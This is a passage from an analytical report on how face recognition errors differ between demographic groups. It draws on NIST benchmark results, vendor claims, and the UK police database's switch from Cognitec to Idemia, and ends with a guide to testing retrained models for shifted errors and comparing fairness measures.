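NIST explains false non-matches differently from false matches. False non-matches depend strongly on how the photograph is taken. An underexposed picture of a dark-skinned person or an overexposed picture of a fair-skinned person loses detail, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short traveller captures the face at an angle. Either problem can lower the similarity score between two pictures of the same person.

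The 2019 results support this explanation, because the order of the groups changed with the type of photograph. In mugshots, false non-match rates were lowest for Black faces and highest for Asian and American Indian faces. In the border pictures, they were generally highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. In good application portraits, false non-matches were so rare that differences between groups were hard to measure. The low rate for Black faces in mugshots may have another cause if their pictures were taken closer together in time, which Grother and colleagues had not yet checked.

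False match rates differ between groups even on excellent portraits. NIST attributes the difference to algorithms that give one group's non-mated pairs higher scores overall, as in the earlier two-group calculation, and says that having too few of the group's faces in training can cause this. Better cameras would not remove such a shift, but a margin loss could in principle reduce or enlarge it.

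The distinction is less clear for very poor images. Grother (2026) showed in the June talk *Face Recognition* that images of different people can get high similarity scores when one image is only 32 by 24 pixels, and that the FMR rises as heads turn away from the camera. NIST's portrait tests are therefore weak evidence about false matches in surveillance video.

### The position in 2026

Grother's 2026 talk included a current example, the algorithm innovatrics_011. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed its developer, Innovatrics, among the most accurate in March 2026. The table shows the algorithm's FMR for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country, using the same threshold for all pairs.

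| Country of birth | FMR | In percent | Relative to Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 0.004 | 1 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 0.027 | 6 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 0.038 | 9 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 0.063 | 15 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 0.065 | 15 |

Even Polish men had a false match rate slightly above the nominal 1 in 33,000. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the rate was about 1 in a million or lower.

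Looking only at young men also understates how much the rates vary. For another algorithm in the talk, mt_003, Grother broke down the rates for six countries by age and sex. Among men aged 20 to 35, the highest country's rate was about 21 times the lowest. Across all ages and both sexes, the rates ranged from about 1 in 76,000, for men aged 20 to 35 in one country, to about 1 in 150, for women over 65 in another, a ratio of about 500.

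Demographic gaps in searches vary just as much from one algorithm to the next. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes tests with a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. With one algorithm, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as Eastern European women. With another, no group had more than three times as many.

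Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women. If nearly all false positives fall within a person's own group and the search runs as separate comparisons, the difference per enrolled woman is about 60-fold. Only 10,675 West African women were enrolled, yet they had about 19 times as many false positives as Eastern European women, which implies a difference of about 50-fold per enrolled woman under the same assumptions. For this reason, NIST warns that the search figures don't carry over to other galleries.

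In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal reported in September 2026 that the ranking of the most accurate algorithms had changed in the latest results, but the differences between demographic groups remained.

### Successive versions from three developers

In 2018, NIST reported that the share of searches that failed to find an enrolled person had fallen from 4% in 2014 to 0.2%. Grother attributed the drop to the industry's wholesale move to convolutional neural networks. Margin losses therefore spread while developers were also replacing their networks.

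Grother and colleagues expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller group differences because they make fewer errors. For false non-matches, this nearly follows from the arithmetic, at least for the error gap. It doesn't follow for false matches, because NIST sets each new version's threshold to the same overall FMR. A more accurate version has a lower FNMR at that threshold, but the FMR of its worst-served group falls only if the network has become better at telling people in that group apart.

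Idemia, Rank One and Paravision have each submitted many versions of their algorithms to NIST. All three companies' algorithms became more accurate or stayed among the most accurate, but the companies' public claims about differences between demographic groups are harder to compare.

- **Idemia.** According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, the 2022 version, Idemia-009, ranked fourth in three accuracy categories. The company said its false match rates were nearly identical across groups and that it was more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported more than 40% fewer errors in visa and border searches than its 2025 version, and a "Top Tier" place for equal false positives. The 2022 claim concerns one-to-one checks and the 2026 claim concerns searches, so together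 they don't show a trend.
- **Rank One.** In 2020, the company said it had the 12th best accuracy when each vendor was judged by its worst-served group, as Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reported. By March 2026, its ROC_020 had the fourth-lowest FNMR on mugshots among more than 350 algorithms. Grother's 2026 talk charts the company's FNMR from 2017 to 2026 and describes the gains as broad and durable. This is good evidence about false non-matches, but it leaves open what happened to false matches.
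- **Paravision.** For June 2023, Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* claims an FNMR below 0.65% in every group at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, and the lowest worst-group FMR of any developer by a wide margin. Its next generation was again among the most accurate in July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

None of these claims gives the worst group's false match rate, or the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, for both an old and a new version. They therefore show that accuracy rose, but not that false matches became more equal across groups. NIST's table allows this comparison because it lists the worst group's rate and the ratio for each submission, along with its date and false non-match rate. Both the rate and the ratio are needed because the ratio can also rise when only the best-served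 group improves.

Across developers, high accuracy is compatible with small demographic differences in false matches, but years of better accuracy have not been enough to produce them. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) repeated NIST's 2019 finding that the most equitable search algorithms also ranked among the most accurate. Three years later, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that differences had shrunk as developers worked on them, but that the amount was difficult to measure. Yet innovatrics_011 combines leading accuracy with a 15-fold difference among young men alone.

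Report 8429 found that FNMR varies more between algorithms than between demographic groups. The company Verihubs infers that choosing a better algorithm matters more than demographic variation. This is reasonable for false non-matches, but the finding doesn't cover false matches, where the differences between groups are much larger.

### Why a shift can't be traced to the loss

If a new version's ratio doubled, NIST's table would show the change but not its cause. Vendors seldom disclose their loss functions, and NIST's 2019 report on searches, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, makes clear that NIST doesn't describe how the compiled software works. Grother and colleagues also didn't try to explain the technical reasons for their results.

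A developer may also change the training photographs, the network, the loss and any score correction in a single release. Developers make some of these changes to do well on NIST's measures. NIST has given them demographic results since 2017, and in 2019 it announced plans to report accuracy in a way that would push them towards equal false positive rates. A smaller ratio between groups' false positive rates after 2019 could come from more varied training data or a correction applied to finished scores, with no change to the loss. Idemia was involved in the Ethical Module, but that doesn't establish that its submissions use the method.

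### Are the errors too small to matter?

Soon after report 8280 appeared, supporters of the technology argued that large ratios between tiny error rates are misleading. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, emphasised that the best search algorithms had undetectable differences in false positives, and that most algorithms had fewer false negatives for Black men than for white men. ITIF also acknowledged that at least six of the most accurate search algorithms had higher false positive rates for Black men.

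*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, by the Security Industry Association, the US trade association for security companies, reports that nearly all country-to-country comparisons outside Somalia had false match rates below 1%. On mugshots, only 4 of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any sex or race. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men.

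The argument is strong for false non-matches. If the FNMR is below 0.65% in every group, as Paravision claims, even travellers from the group with the highest rate would rarely need a second attempt at a gate.

A false match rate of 1% is a lenient standard, more than 300 times the overall rate at which NIST sets the threshold. Most country-to-country comparisons are also easy, because only 24 of the 576 combinations of the 24 countries pair people from the same country, where false matches are most common. Also pairing people of the same age group and sex produces rates such as the 1 in 35, or nearly 3%, for older Nigerian women.

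Still, innovatrics_011 had a false match rate of 0.065% for young Ghanaian men, and the highest rate for any group in the mt_003 results was below 1%. In a one-to-one check, a false match also requires someone to try to pass as another person, which seldom happens at a border gate or on a phone. For these uses, the best algorithms can have low absolute error rates for many groups even when the ratios between groups are large.

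An operator can reduce false matches further by raising the threshold, and an accurate algorithm will still miss few mated pairs. In March 2026 Iris ID's algorithm, which ranked only 112th on border photographs, missed 1.08% of mated pairs at an FMR of 1 in a million. Grother and colleagues list a higher threshold among the possible remedies. It should reduce false matches in every group, but it can increase the ratio between groups, as the earlier two-group calculation showed.

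The argument is weakest for searches, because each search makes many comparisons and any of them can produce a false match. Suppose a gallery holds 1,000 people, all from the searched person's group. At the rates in the association's own example, and if the comparisons are independent, someone who isn't enrolled has a false match in about 10% of searches for a white man, 22% for a Black man and 63% for a Black woman. A police gallery can hold millions of faces, so an operator would need a far stricter threshold, or a search engine that corrects its scores, to keep false matches rare for the group with the highest false match rate.

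## British police and the national database search algorithm

British police search a shared national collection of custody photographs, the Police National Database (PND). Two decisions have affected how the search's errors are distributed between demographic groups. In 2024, police chiefs briefly raised the existing algorithm's threshold without changing its output geometry. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has since bought another company's algorithm, which has a different geometry and its own threshold.

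### From a CCTV still to a list of candidates

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the existing algorithm explains how a search works. Police start with a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. Software from Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody images and returns the most similar as a candidate list. A trained operator looks through the list. If the operator sees a match, an investigating officer reviews it and must find other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

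Two settings control the list: the maximum number of candidates and the threshold. Without a threshold, every search returns a full list, even if the person isn't in the database. With one, the list may be empty. Testers therefore count errors per search instead of per pair:

- **false positive rate:** the share of searches for someone who is not in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold
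- **miss rate:** the share of searches for someone who is in the database that fail to return that person

A false positive does little to the unknown person in the picture. It can, however, turn somebody in the database into a suspect.

### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the version police use. The laboratory, a British measurement institute, worked with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers posed for custody-style portraits and for phone and camera pictures indoors and outdoors, and took selfies.

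The reference database held one portrait of each volunteer and about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, split equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and White people. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. It then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own portrait left out, so any candidate above the threshold was wrong.

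With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at different thresholds, in percent. Searches are grouped by the demographic group of the person searched for, and each group had between 45 and 86 volunteers.

| Group | False positives, 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Misses, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
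| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 17.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| Everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 8.1 |

At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned at least one person. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points, about twice what it would be if the searches were independent, because the same 60 women appear in many searches and some of them resemble many other people. The true rate for similar women and pictures is therefore probably between 5% and 15%.

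*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at some settings. The arithmetic is right, but the White women's rate of 0.1% probably comes from a single false positive in about 800 searches, so the true ratio could plausibly be 20, or far more than 100. The difference between the two rates, about 10 percentage points, is much better established.

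The average for an ethnic group can also mislead. At this threshold, the rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole but 0.4% for Black men. The rate also varied by age and was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

Raising the threshold lowered false positive rates for everyone but increased the ratio between groups, as in the two-group calculation at the start. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 shrank the gap between the rates for Black and White women from 57 percentage points to 10, but increased the ratio of those rates from about 5 to about 100.

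### Whose faces end up on the list

Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person searched for, so the mix of groups among them also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70 and with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and White men 4%.

The laboratory then reweighted the searches to match recent arrests. Black women's share of wrong candidates fell to 9%, which was still about nine times their 1% share of those arrests. Asian men made up 27% of wrong candidates, nearly four times their 7% share of arrests. White men's share of wrong candidates rose to 29%, but they accounted for 69% of arrests.

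These estimates assume an evenly balanced database like the test's, but the real one is surely not balanced. If it mirrored the arrests, it would hold about 13 million images of White men, more than 400 times as many as the test database, but only about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many. White men would then have many more chances of a false match than in the test. That could narrow the differences in false positive rates or even reverse them, as happened in Drozdowski and colleagues' mostly male gallery.

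The volunteers' pictures, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, were also much better than a typical CCTV still. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores, and that the best threshold may change as a result. The table is therefore good evidence of which groups' faces the algorithm confuses most easily, but weaker evidence of how often it confuses them in police work.

### The threshold goes up, then down again

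Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the test results became public. According to Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal papers of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), a review by the same laboratory had found more wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The council ordered that the threshold be raised to a level where the bias was much smaller.

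The order lasted about a month. Forces complained that the system was producing fewer leads, and the old setting returned in October. Wilding and Boffey don't name the body that took this second decision. According to the council's papers, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. They describe a significant reduction in bias by race, age and sex, but also "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

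Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the reporters which threshold police now use, but it is probably 0.80 or lower. The Home Office writes that at the operational setting, the algorithm finds an enrolled person in over 99% of searches. In the test, it did so in 99.0% of searches at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. At 0.80, one in ten searches for unenrolled Black women produced a false positive, and at 0.75 nearly four in ten did, although the Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

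Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 in the test gives an idea of what the higher threshold did, although the actual values may have been different. This step lowered the false positive rate by 8.7 percentage points for Black women, 4.9 for Asian men, 3.0 for Asian women and 0.4 for Black men. White people already had almost no false positives. The miss rate rose by 3.6 points for Black men, 1.8 for both White women and White men, and 1.4 for Black women, but hardly changed for Asian people.

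Whether the lost leads were worth keeping depends on how many were correct. Even at 0.90, the strictest threshold tested, the algorithm still found 92% of the people who were in the database. If police pictures were as clear as the volunteers' pictures, and only 14% of searches returned anyone at the higher threshold, then at most about 15% of all searches were for someone in the database. In that case, of the 56 searches in every 100 that used to return a candidate, at least 41 would have returned only the wrong people.

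Real probes are often much worse, though, and blur lowers the scores of true matches. With poor pictures, a higher threshold also removes correct leads, so the forces' complaint may have been partly justified. The drop from 56% to 14% does not show whether it was, because it counts searches that returned anyone, including the wrong person. To judge how much the change hurt investigations, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost candidates later turned out to be the person police wanted.

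The share of searches that return a candidate has since been even higher. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites inspectors' figures of 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% produced at least one possible match. This is consistent with a return to a lower threshold, but the inspectors may have counted searches differently from the police chiefs' council.

On 5 December 2025, the data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that forces had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

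### The replacement from Idemia

The replacement, MBSS, comes from Idemia, whose researchers helped to develop the Ethical Module. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the ministry chose MBSS in an open competition that took account of the algorithms' performance in its own test environment. MBSS will run a new national face matching service.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeats the Cognitec test with the same volunteers and almost the same database. Idemia uses a different scale, on which true matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922. When the volunteer wasn't in the database, no wrong candidate scored above 3,051. Any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 therefore gave no false positives and no misses, for women and men of all three ethnic groups and for every age group.

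The groups' scores can differ even when the result is perfect. To see the differences, the laboratory also set thresholds that were deliberately too low or too high. The next table compares the two algorithms, in percent, at settings with roughly similar overall error rates, because their thresholds can't be compared directly.

| Group | False positives: Cognitec, 0.80 | Idemia, 2212 | Cognitec, 0.75 | Idemia, 1860 | Misses: Cognitec, 0.90 | Idemia, 8640 |
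|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9 | 3.8 | 38.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| Black men | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Asian women | 3.0 | 2.1 | 20.9 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Asian men | 5.3 | 2.8 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| White women | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| White men | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Everyone | 2.7 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 10.0 |

Idemia's algorithm spread false positives far more evenly across demographic groups than Cognitec's. Black women's false positive rate was 24 times White men's with Cognitec at a threshold of 0.75, but only twice White men's with Idemia at 1860. The overall rate fell, and the rates for Black and Asian women roughly halved, but those for White women and men more than doubled. Changing the threshold with the face representations fixed couldn't have produced this pattern, because it moves every group's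 false positive rate in the same direction, if it changes them at all.

At a very strict threshold, Cognitec's algorithm missed Black men most often. Idemia's missed Black women most often, and women in general became easier to miss than men. Police have no reason to use a threshold as high as 8640 on clear pictures, but blur lowers the scores of true matches, so this order gives some indication of who would be missed first in poor pictures.

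At a threshold such as 3500, the new algorithm reduced errors for every group. Compared with Cognitec's algorithm at 0.80, it removed false positives from 9.9% of searches for Black women and misses from about 1% of searches in every group. White men already had no false positives, so only their misses fell. Most of this improvement comes from the wide separation between the scores of true and false matches. The more even spread of false positives across groups matters only where those scores overlap, and they no longer overlapped on the volunteers' pictures.

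It is uncertain how well that separation would hold in police use. The test found no errors among 60 Black women, but errors could still affect up to about 5% of Black women. Searching 19 million images instead of 180,000 also gives about 100 times as many chances of finding a lookalike, so the highest scores for wrong matches would probably rise. The laboratory left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were as high as those of true matches.

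The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm has "no statistically significant bias". This is true at thresholds in the error-free range. However, the laboratory found significant differences in misses by sex and ethnicity at a threshold of 7727, and in false positives by age at a threshold of 2010. In its own summary, the Home Office refers more precisely to settings with no significant variation and promises to monitor the service in use.

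It is unclear whether the new algorithm has replaced Cognitec's. In December 2025 the Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, lists both companies as suppliers to British police in 2026, but that doesn't show whose algorithm searches the national database. In November 2026, inspectors still described bias in the algorithm, which suggests that Cognitec's was in use for at least part of their inspection.

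### Undisclosed loss functions

The test reports and the Home Office's summaries don't identify the loss function behind either product or describe the networks or training photographs. Idemia gave the laboratory a program that encodes images and runs searches, which allowed it to measure errors but not explain them. In a paper on its police product, IDEMIA Public Security (2025) writes that modern systems use deep learning and extensive datasets, which would describe almost any recent face recognition system.

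Idemia's part in the Ethical Module doesn't show that MBSS or the company's entries in NIST's tests contain the module or any margin loss.

The laboratory compared an old product with a recent one. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A newer Cognitec version might have provided some of the improvement, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the loss function, or even from the choice of company.

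### How officers used the results

The Home Office defended the existing system mainly by saying that people check its results. In December 2025 it wrote that the algorithm makes no decisions, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the searches. The laboratory had not tested the human checks, because no officers judged the candidates in its volunteers' searches.

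The inspectorate published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of existing images, on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

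These failures matter more for groups with more false positives. A careless check does no harm if the search returns no one, but a Black woman in the database is more likely than a White man to be returned in a search for someone else. False matches are also especially hard to spot because the software selects the people who look most like the suspect.

Inspectors found that some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which made the results less reliable. They also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could still be falsely matched. CaraComp adds that police did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

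The number of people this has harmed is unknown. According to the police chiefs' papers, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That is some evidence that the checks usually work, but it leaves out people whom police questioned and released. Missing records would also make mistakes harder to find.

Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that officers were treating results as evidence. Pete Fussey, a University of Southampton professor who used to advise police on face recognition, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of such systems. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' council's lead on the subject, replied that police remain committed to "ethical, proportionate and responsible use" and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's potential.

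The inspectors also reported that the law had not kept up with the technology and called for a clearer statutory framework and stronger national standards. The government had already announced legislation a week earlier, on 4 November, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of the technology.

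## How to test a changed model for shifted errors

The National Physical Laboratory measured how the errors of Cognitec's and Idemia's algorithms varied between demographic groups without knowing either product's loss function. An operator can do the same when a supplier retrains a model with a new loss. The main danger is that a badly chosen threshold or set of test pairs will create an apparent shift in errors or hide a real one.

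The international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024). Testers can apply it without detailed knowledge of an algorithm, so it suits commercial products, but it gives no guidance on what causes a difference between groups. A tester who follows the standard can therefore find a shift without learning whether the new loss function caused it.

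### Planning the comparison

ISO/IEC require testers to write a plan before measuring anything. The plan must list the groups, the error rates and the measures of difference, and state how large a difference would matter. It must also set a target sample size and the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a missed effect. Without a plan, a supplier could nearly always find a figure on which the new model looks fairer, because a before-and-after test produces so many figures.

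The standard leaves it to regulators and buyers to define an acceptable difference. For example, a police force might reject any update that raises a group's FMR by more than half, regardless of the change in the average FMR.

Group labels should not come from the photographs. ISO/IEC advise against inferring ethnicity or gender from a face image, because anything that distorts the image, such as a lens, can then affect both the label and the similarity score. Sex labels must come from self-report or DNA. RFW falls short because software assigned some of its labels.

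Kotwal and Marcel (2025) point out in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* that the groups should also be alike in every respect except the demographic one. Comparing people in masks with people without them would not test fairness. In a before-and-after test, such differences partly cancel because both models process the same photographs. They don't cancel fully if the new loss changes how the model handles masks or blur, as a quality-dependent margin is designed to do.

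The tester should also count the images that each system fails to process. A system that uses MagFace's embedding length as a quality check might reject more of one group's photographs after retraining, and the error rates would then leave out those photographs. The standard covers these failures as well as the FMR and FNMR.

### The old threshold, then a new one

Retraining changes every embedding, so the old threshold no longer has a fixed meaning. A margin loss makes matching pairs closer than non-matching ones, but *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* notes that it involves no assumptions about absolute distances. A cosine threshold of 0.32 can therefore be much stricter under one loss than under another.

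Measuring the new model at the old threshold is still useful, because those are the errors people will experience if an operator installs the update without changing the settings. The tester then finds the single threshold that gives the new model the intended overall FMR and compares the groups at that threshold.

The table shows an invented example with four groups and one million pairs of strangers from within each group. FMRs are per 100,000 comparisons, and the intended FMR is 10.

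| Group | FMR: old model, 0.32 | FMR: new model, 0.32 | FMR: new model, 0.27 | FNMR: old model, 0.32 | FNMR: new model, 0.32 | FNMR: new model, 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| B | 6 | 1.0 | 11 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| C | 10 | 1.2 | 12 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| D | 20 | 1.7 | 15 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Average | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

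The old threshold is too strict for the new model. This is largely why, at that threshold, the update seems to cut false matches tenfold and raise false non-matches by half, with the largest rise in group D. At a threshold of 0.27, the new model has the same overall FMR as the old one and fewer false non-matches in every group, so it is more accurate. It also produces fewer false matches in groups A and D and more in B and C.

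The tester has to use the same reset threshold for everybody, which is also how Linghu and colleagues read the ISO/IEC standard. The tester should choose the threshold on one set of people and measure errors on another. Otherwise the overall FMR matches the target exactly by construction, and the tester can't see how far it would drift in use.

### Pairs from within each group

The test should pair strangers from the same group, as NIST does. In a before-and-after test, random pairing understates false matches and can also distort the threshold.

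In a test set with four equal groups, about a quarter of random pairs come from the same group. If false matches are a tenth as common across groups as within them, the overall FMR is about a third of the average FMR within groups. A new loss that eliminated false matches across groups and changed nothing within them would reduce the overall FMR by 23% at the old threshold. If a tester then lowered the threshold to restore the old overall rate, the average FMR within groups would rise by 30%, even though the new loss had not made people within any group harder to tell apart.

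The target false match rate (FMR) should be measured on pairs of people from the same group, with each group weighted by how often its members will use the system. NIST sets its thresholds on randomly paired mugshots, so a change in a group's FMR between two versions of a product could partly result from how the threshold was set.

RFW uses pairs of different people who are hard to tell apart, which makes errors more frequent, so a test needs fewer pairs. But if a tester picks the pairs that the old model found hardest, the old model will do badly on them because of how they were chosen, and almost any new model will look like an improvement. The tester should instead select pairs with a third model or use all pairs.

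### Summary measures that disagree

With 50 groups, as in NIST's table, nobody can weigh every pair of figures by eye, so testers condense them. Write e for a group's error rate and D for the number of groups. Besides the error gap and the error ratio, four groups or more commonly get one of these measures:

- **Worst over geometric mean:** the highest e divided by the D-th root of the product of all the group rates. It equals 1 when all groups have the same rate.
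- **Gini coefficient:** D/(D−1) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2D²ē), where ē is the average rate. It runs from 0 (equal rates) to 1.
- **Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR):** 1 − (α · FMR gap + (1 − α) · FNMR gap), where α sets the weight of false matches. It equals 1 when both gaps are zero, so higher is better.

The ISO/IEC standard offers the difference and the ratio for comparing two groups, and the geometric-mean measure and the Gini coefficient for more than two. According to Öztürk and colleagues, the standard prescribes no single score. ISO/IEC have already marked it for revision.

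Applied to the example, the measures contradict each other. The table compares the old model at 0.32 with the new one at 0.27.

| Measure | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Error gap | 16 → 13 per 100,000 | 1.0 → 1.4 points |
| Error ratio | 5.0 → 7.5 | 2.0 → 4.5 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 2.4 → 1.9 | 1.5 → 2.2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.43 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.39 |

For false matches, the gap, the geometric-mean measure and the Gini coefficient all improved because the worst-served group's rate fell from 20 to 15. The ratio got worse because group A's rate halved. A supplier and its critics could therefore use correct figures to support opposite conclusions. Neither figure would show that group B's false match rate nearly doubled, which is the change that matters most to people in that group.

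Every measure of the difference in false non-matches between groups got worse, even though every group had fewer of them, because group D improved less than the others. An operator who rejected the new model because of these measures would leave all four groups with more false non-matches than the new model would produce.

The FDR combines the two kinds of error. With α at 0.5, it falls from 0.9949 to 0.9929, so the old model scores better. The FMR gap is 0.00016 and the FNMR gap is 0.01, so false matches contribute less than 2% of the penalty, and even a tenfold rise in the FMR gap would have little effect. The FDR is therefore a poor choice at strict thresholds unless α is very close to 1. Other combined scores avoid this imbalance by using ratios or Gini coefficients, but they share the weaknesses of those measures.

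The same conflicts appear in real results. Among the language models that Öztürk and colleagues tested on IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B had the smallest FMR gap between ethnic groups, 2 percentage points, at the threshold where its overall FMR and FNMR were equal. Qwen2-VL-2B had a gap of 10 points but a lower Gini coefficient (0.059, compared with 0.092 for FaceLLM-8B) because its error rates were high for every group. At stricter thresholds, some groups had almost no false matches, so the ratio and the geometric-mean measure became infinite for several models even though the gap was 0.2 points or less.

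Papers can use different formulas for a measure with the same name. Öztürk and colleagues leave out the factor D/(D−1), so with four groups their Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.75. Their values need to be multiplied by 4/3 before they are compared with those of Linghu and colleagues.

*Adaptive Calibration* proposes a score suited to model updates. It orders the groups from worst to best served by the old system and counts how many improve before the first one that doesn't. The paper applies the score to how well comparison scores rank mated pairs above non-mated ones, but it also works for error rates. In the example, the score for false non-matches is four out of four. For false matches it is one out of four, because D improves and C, the next group, does not. The score rewards helping the worst-served groups first, and narrowing the gap by making better-served groups worse doesn't raise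 it. It doesn't measure the size of the changes, so the full table of group rates should always accompany it.

### Counting errors and people

False matches are so rare that even a large test can contain very few. If a tester finds none in n independent pairs, the true FMR is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding no false matches in 300,000 pairs bounds the FMR at about 0.00001. That is enough to check a phone, but it can't show whether one group's rate is 0.000001 and another's is 0.000009.

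To estimate a rate rather than bound it, the tester needs to observe enough errors. At an FMR of 0.00003, about 3.3 million pairs will produce an expected 100 false matches, which gives the rate a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 20%. The ratio between two groups with 100 false matches each is uncertain by a factor of about 1.3, so a measured ratio of 2 has an interval of about 1.5 to 2.6. The group with the lowest FMR needs the most pairs, and NIST has found groups with less than a hundredth of the worst group's FMR. If the lower rate is based on only three errors, the ratio is too uncertain to be useful.

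In the invented example, each group has a million pairs, so A's false matches fell from 40 to 20. The old ratio of 5.0 has an interval of about 3.6 to 7.0, and the new ratio of 7.5 has an interval of about 4.7 to 12. If the two results are treated as independent, the ratios differ by only 1.4 standard errors, so the apparent worsening could easily be chance. B's rise from 60 false matches to 110 is 3.8 standard errors, which makes it the best-established change, although none of the summary measures revealed it.

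Linghu and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on Balancedface with ArcFace and again with AdaFace. On RFW, AdaFace raised the share of mated pairs matched from 74.1% to 78.3%. It made false non-matches slightly more equal across groups, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.135 to 0.121, but the coefficient for false matches rose from 0.64 to 0.94. The new loss might have caused that rise, but so could just two false matches falling in different groups. If each model made only 11 false matches, as the coefficients suggest, a split of 8, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.64, and one of 10, 1, 0 and 0 gives 0.94.

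#### Pairs that share people

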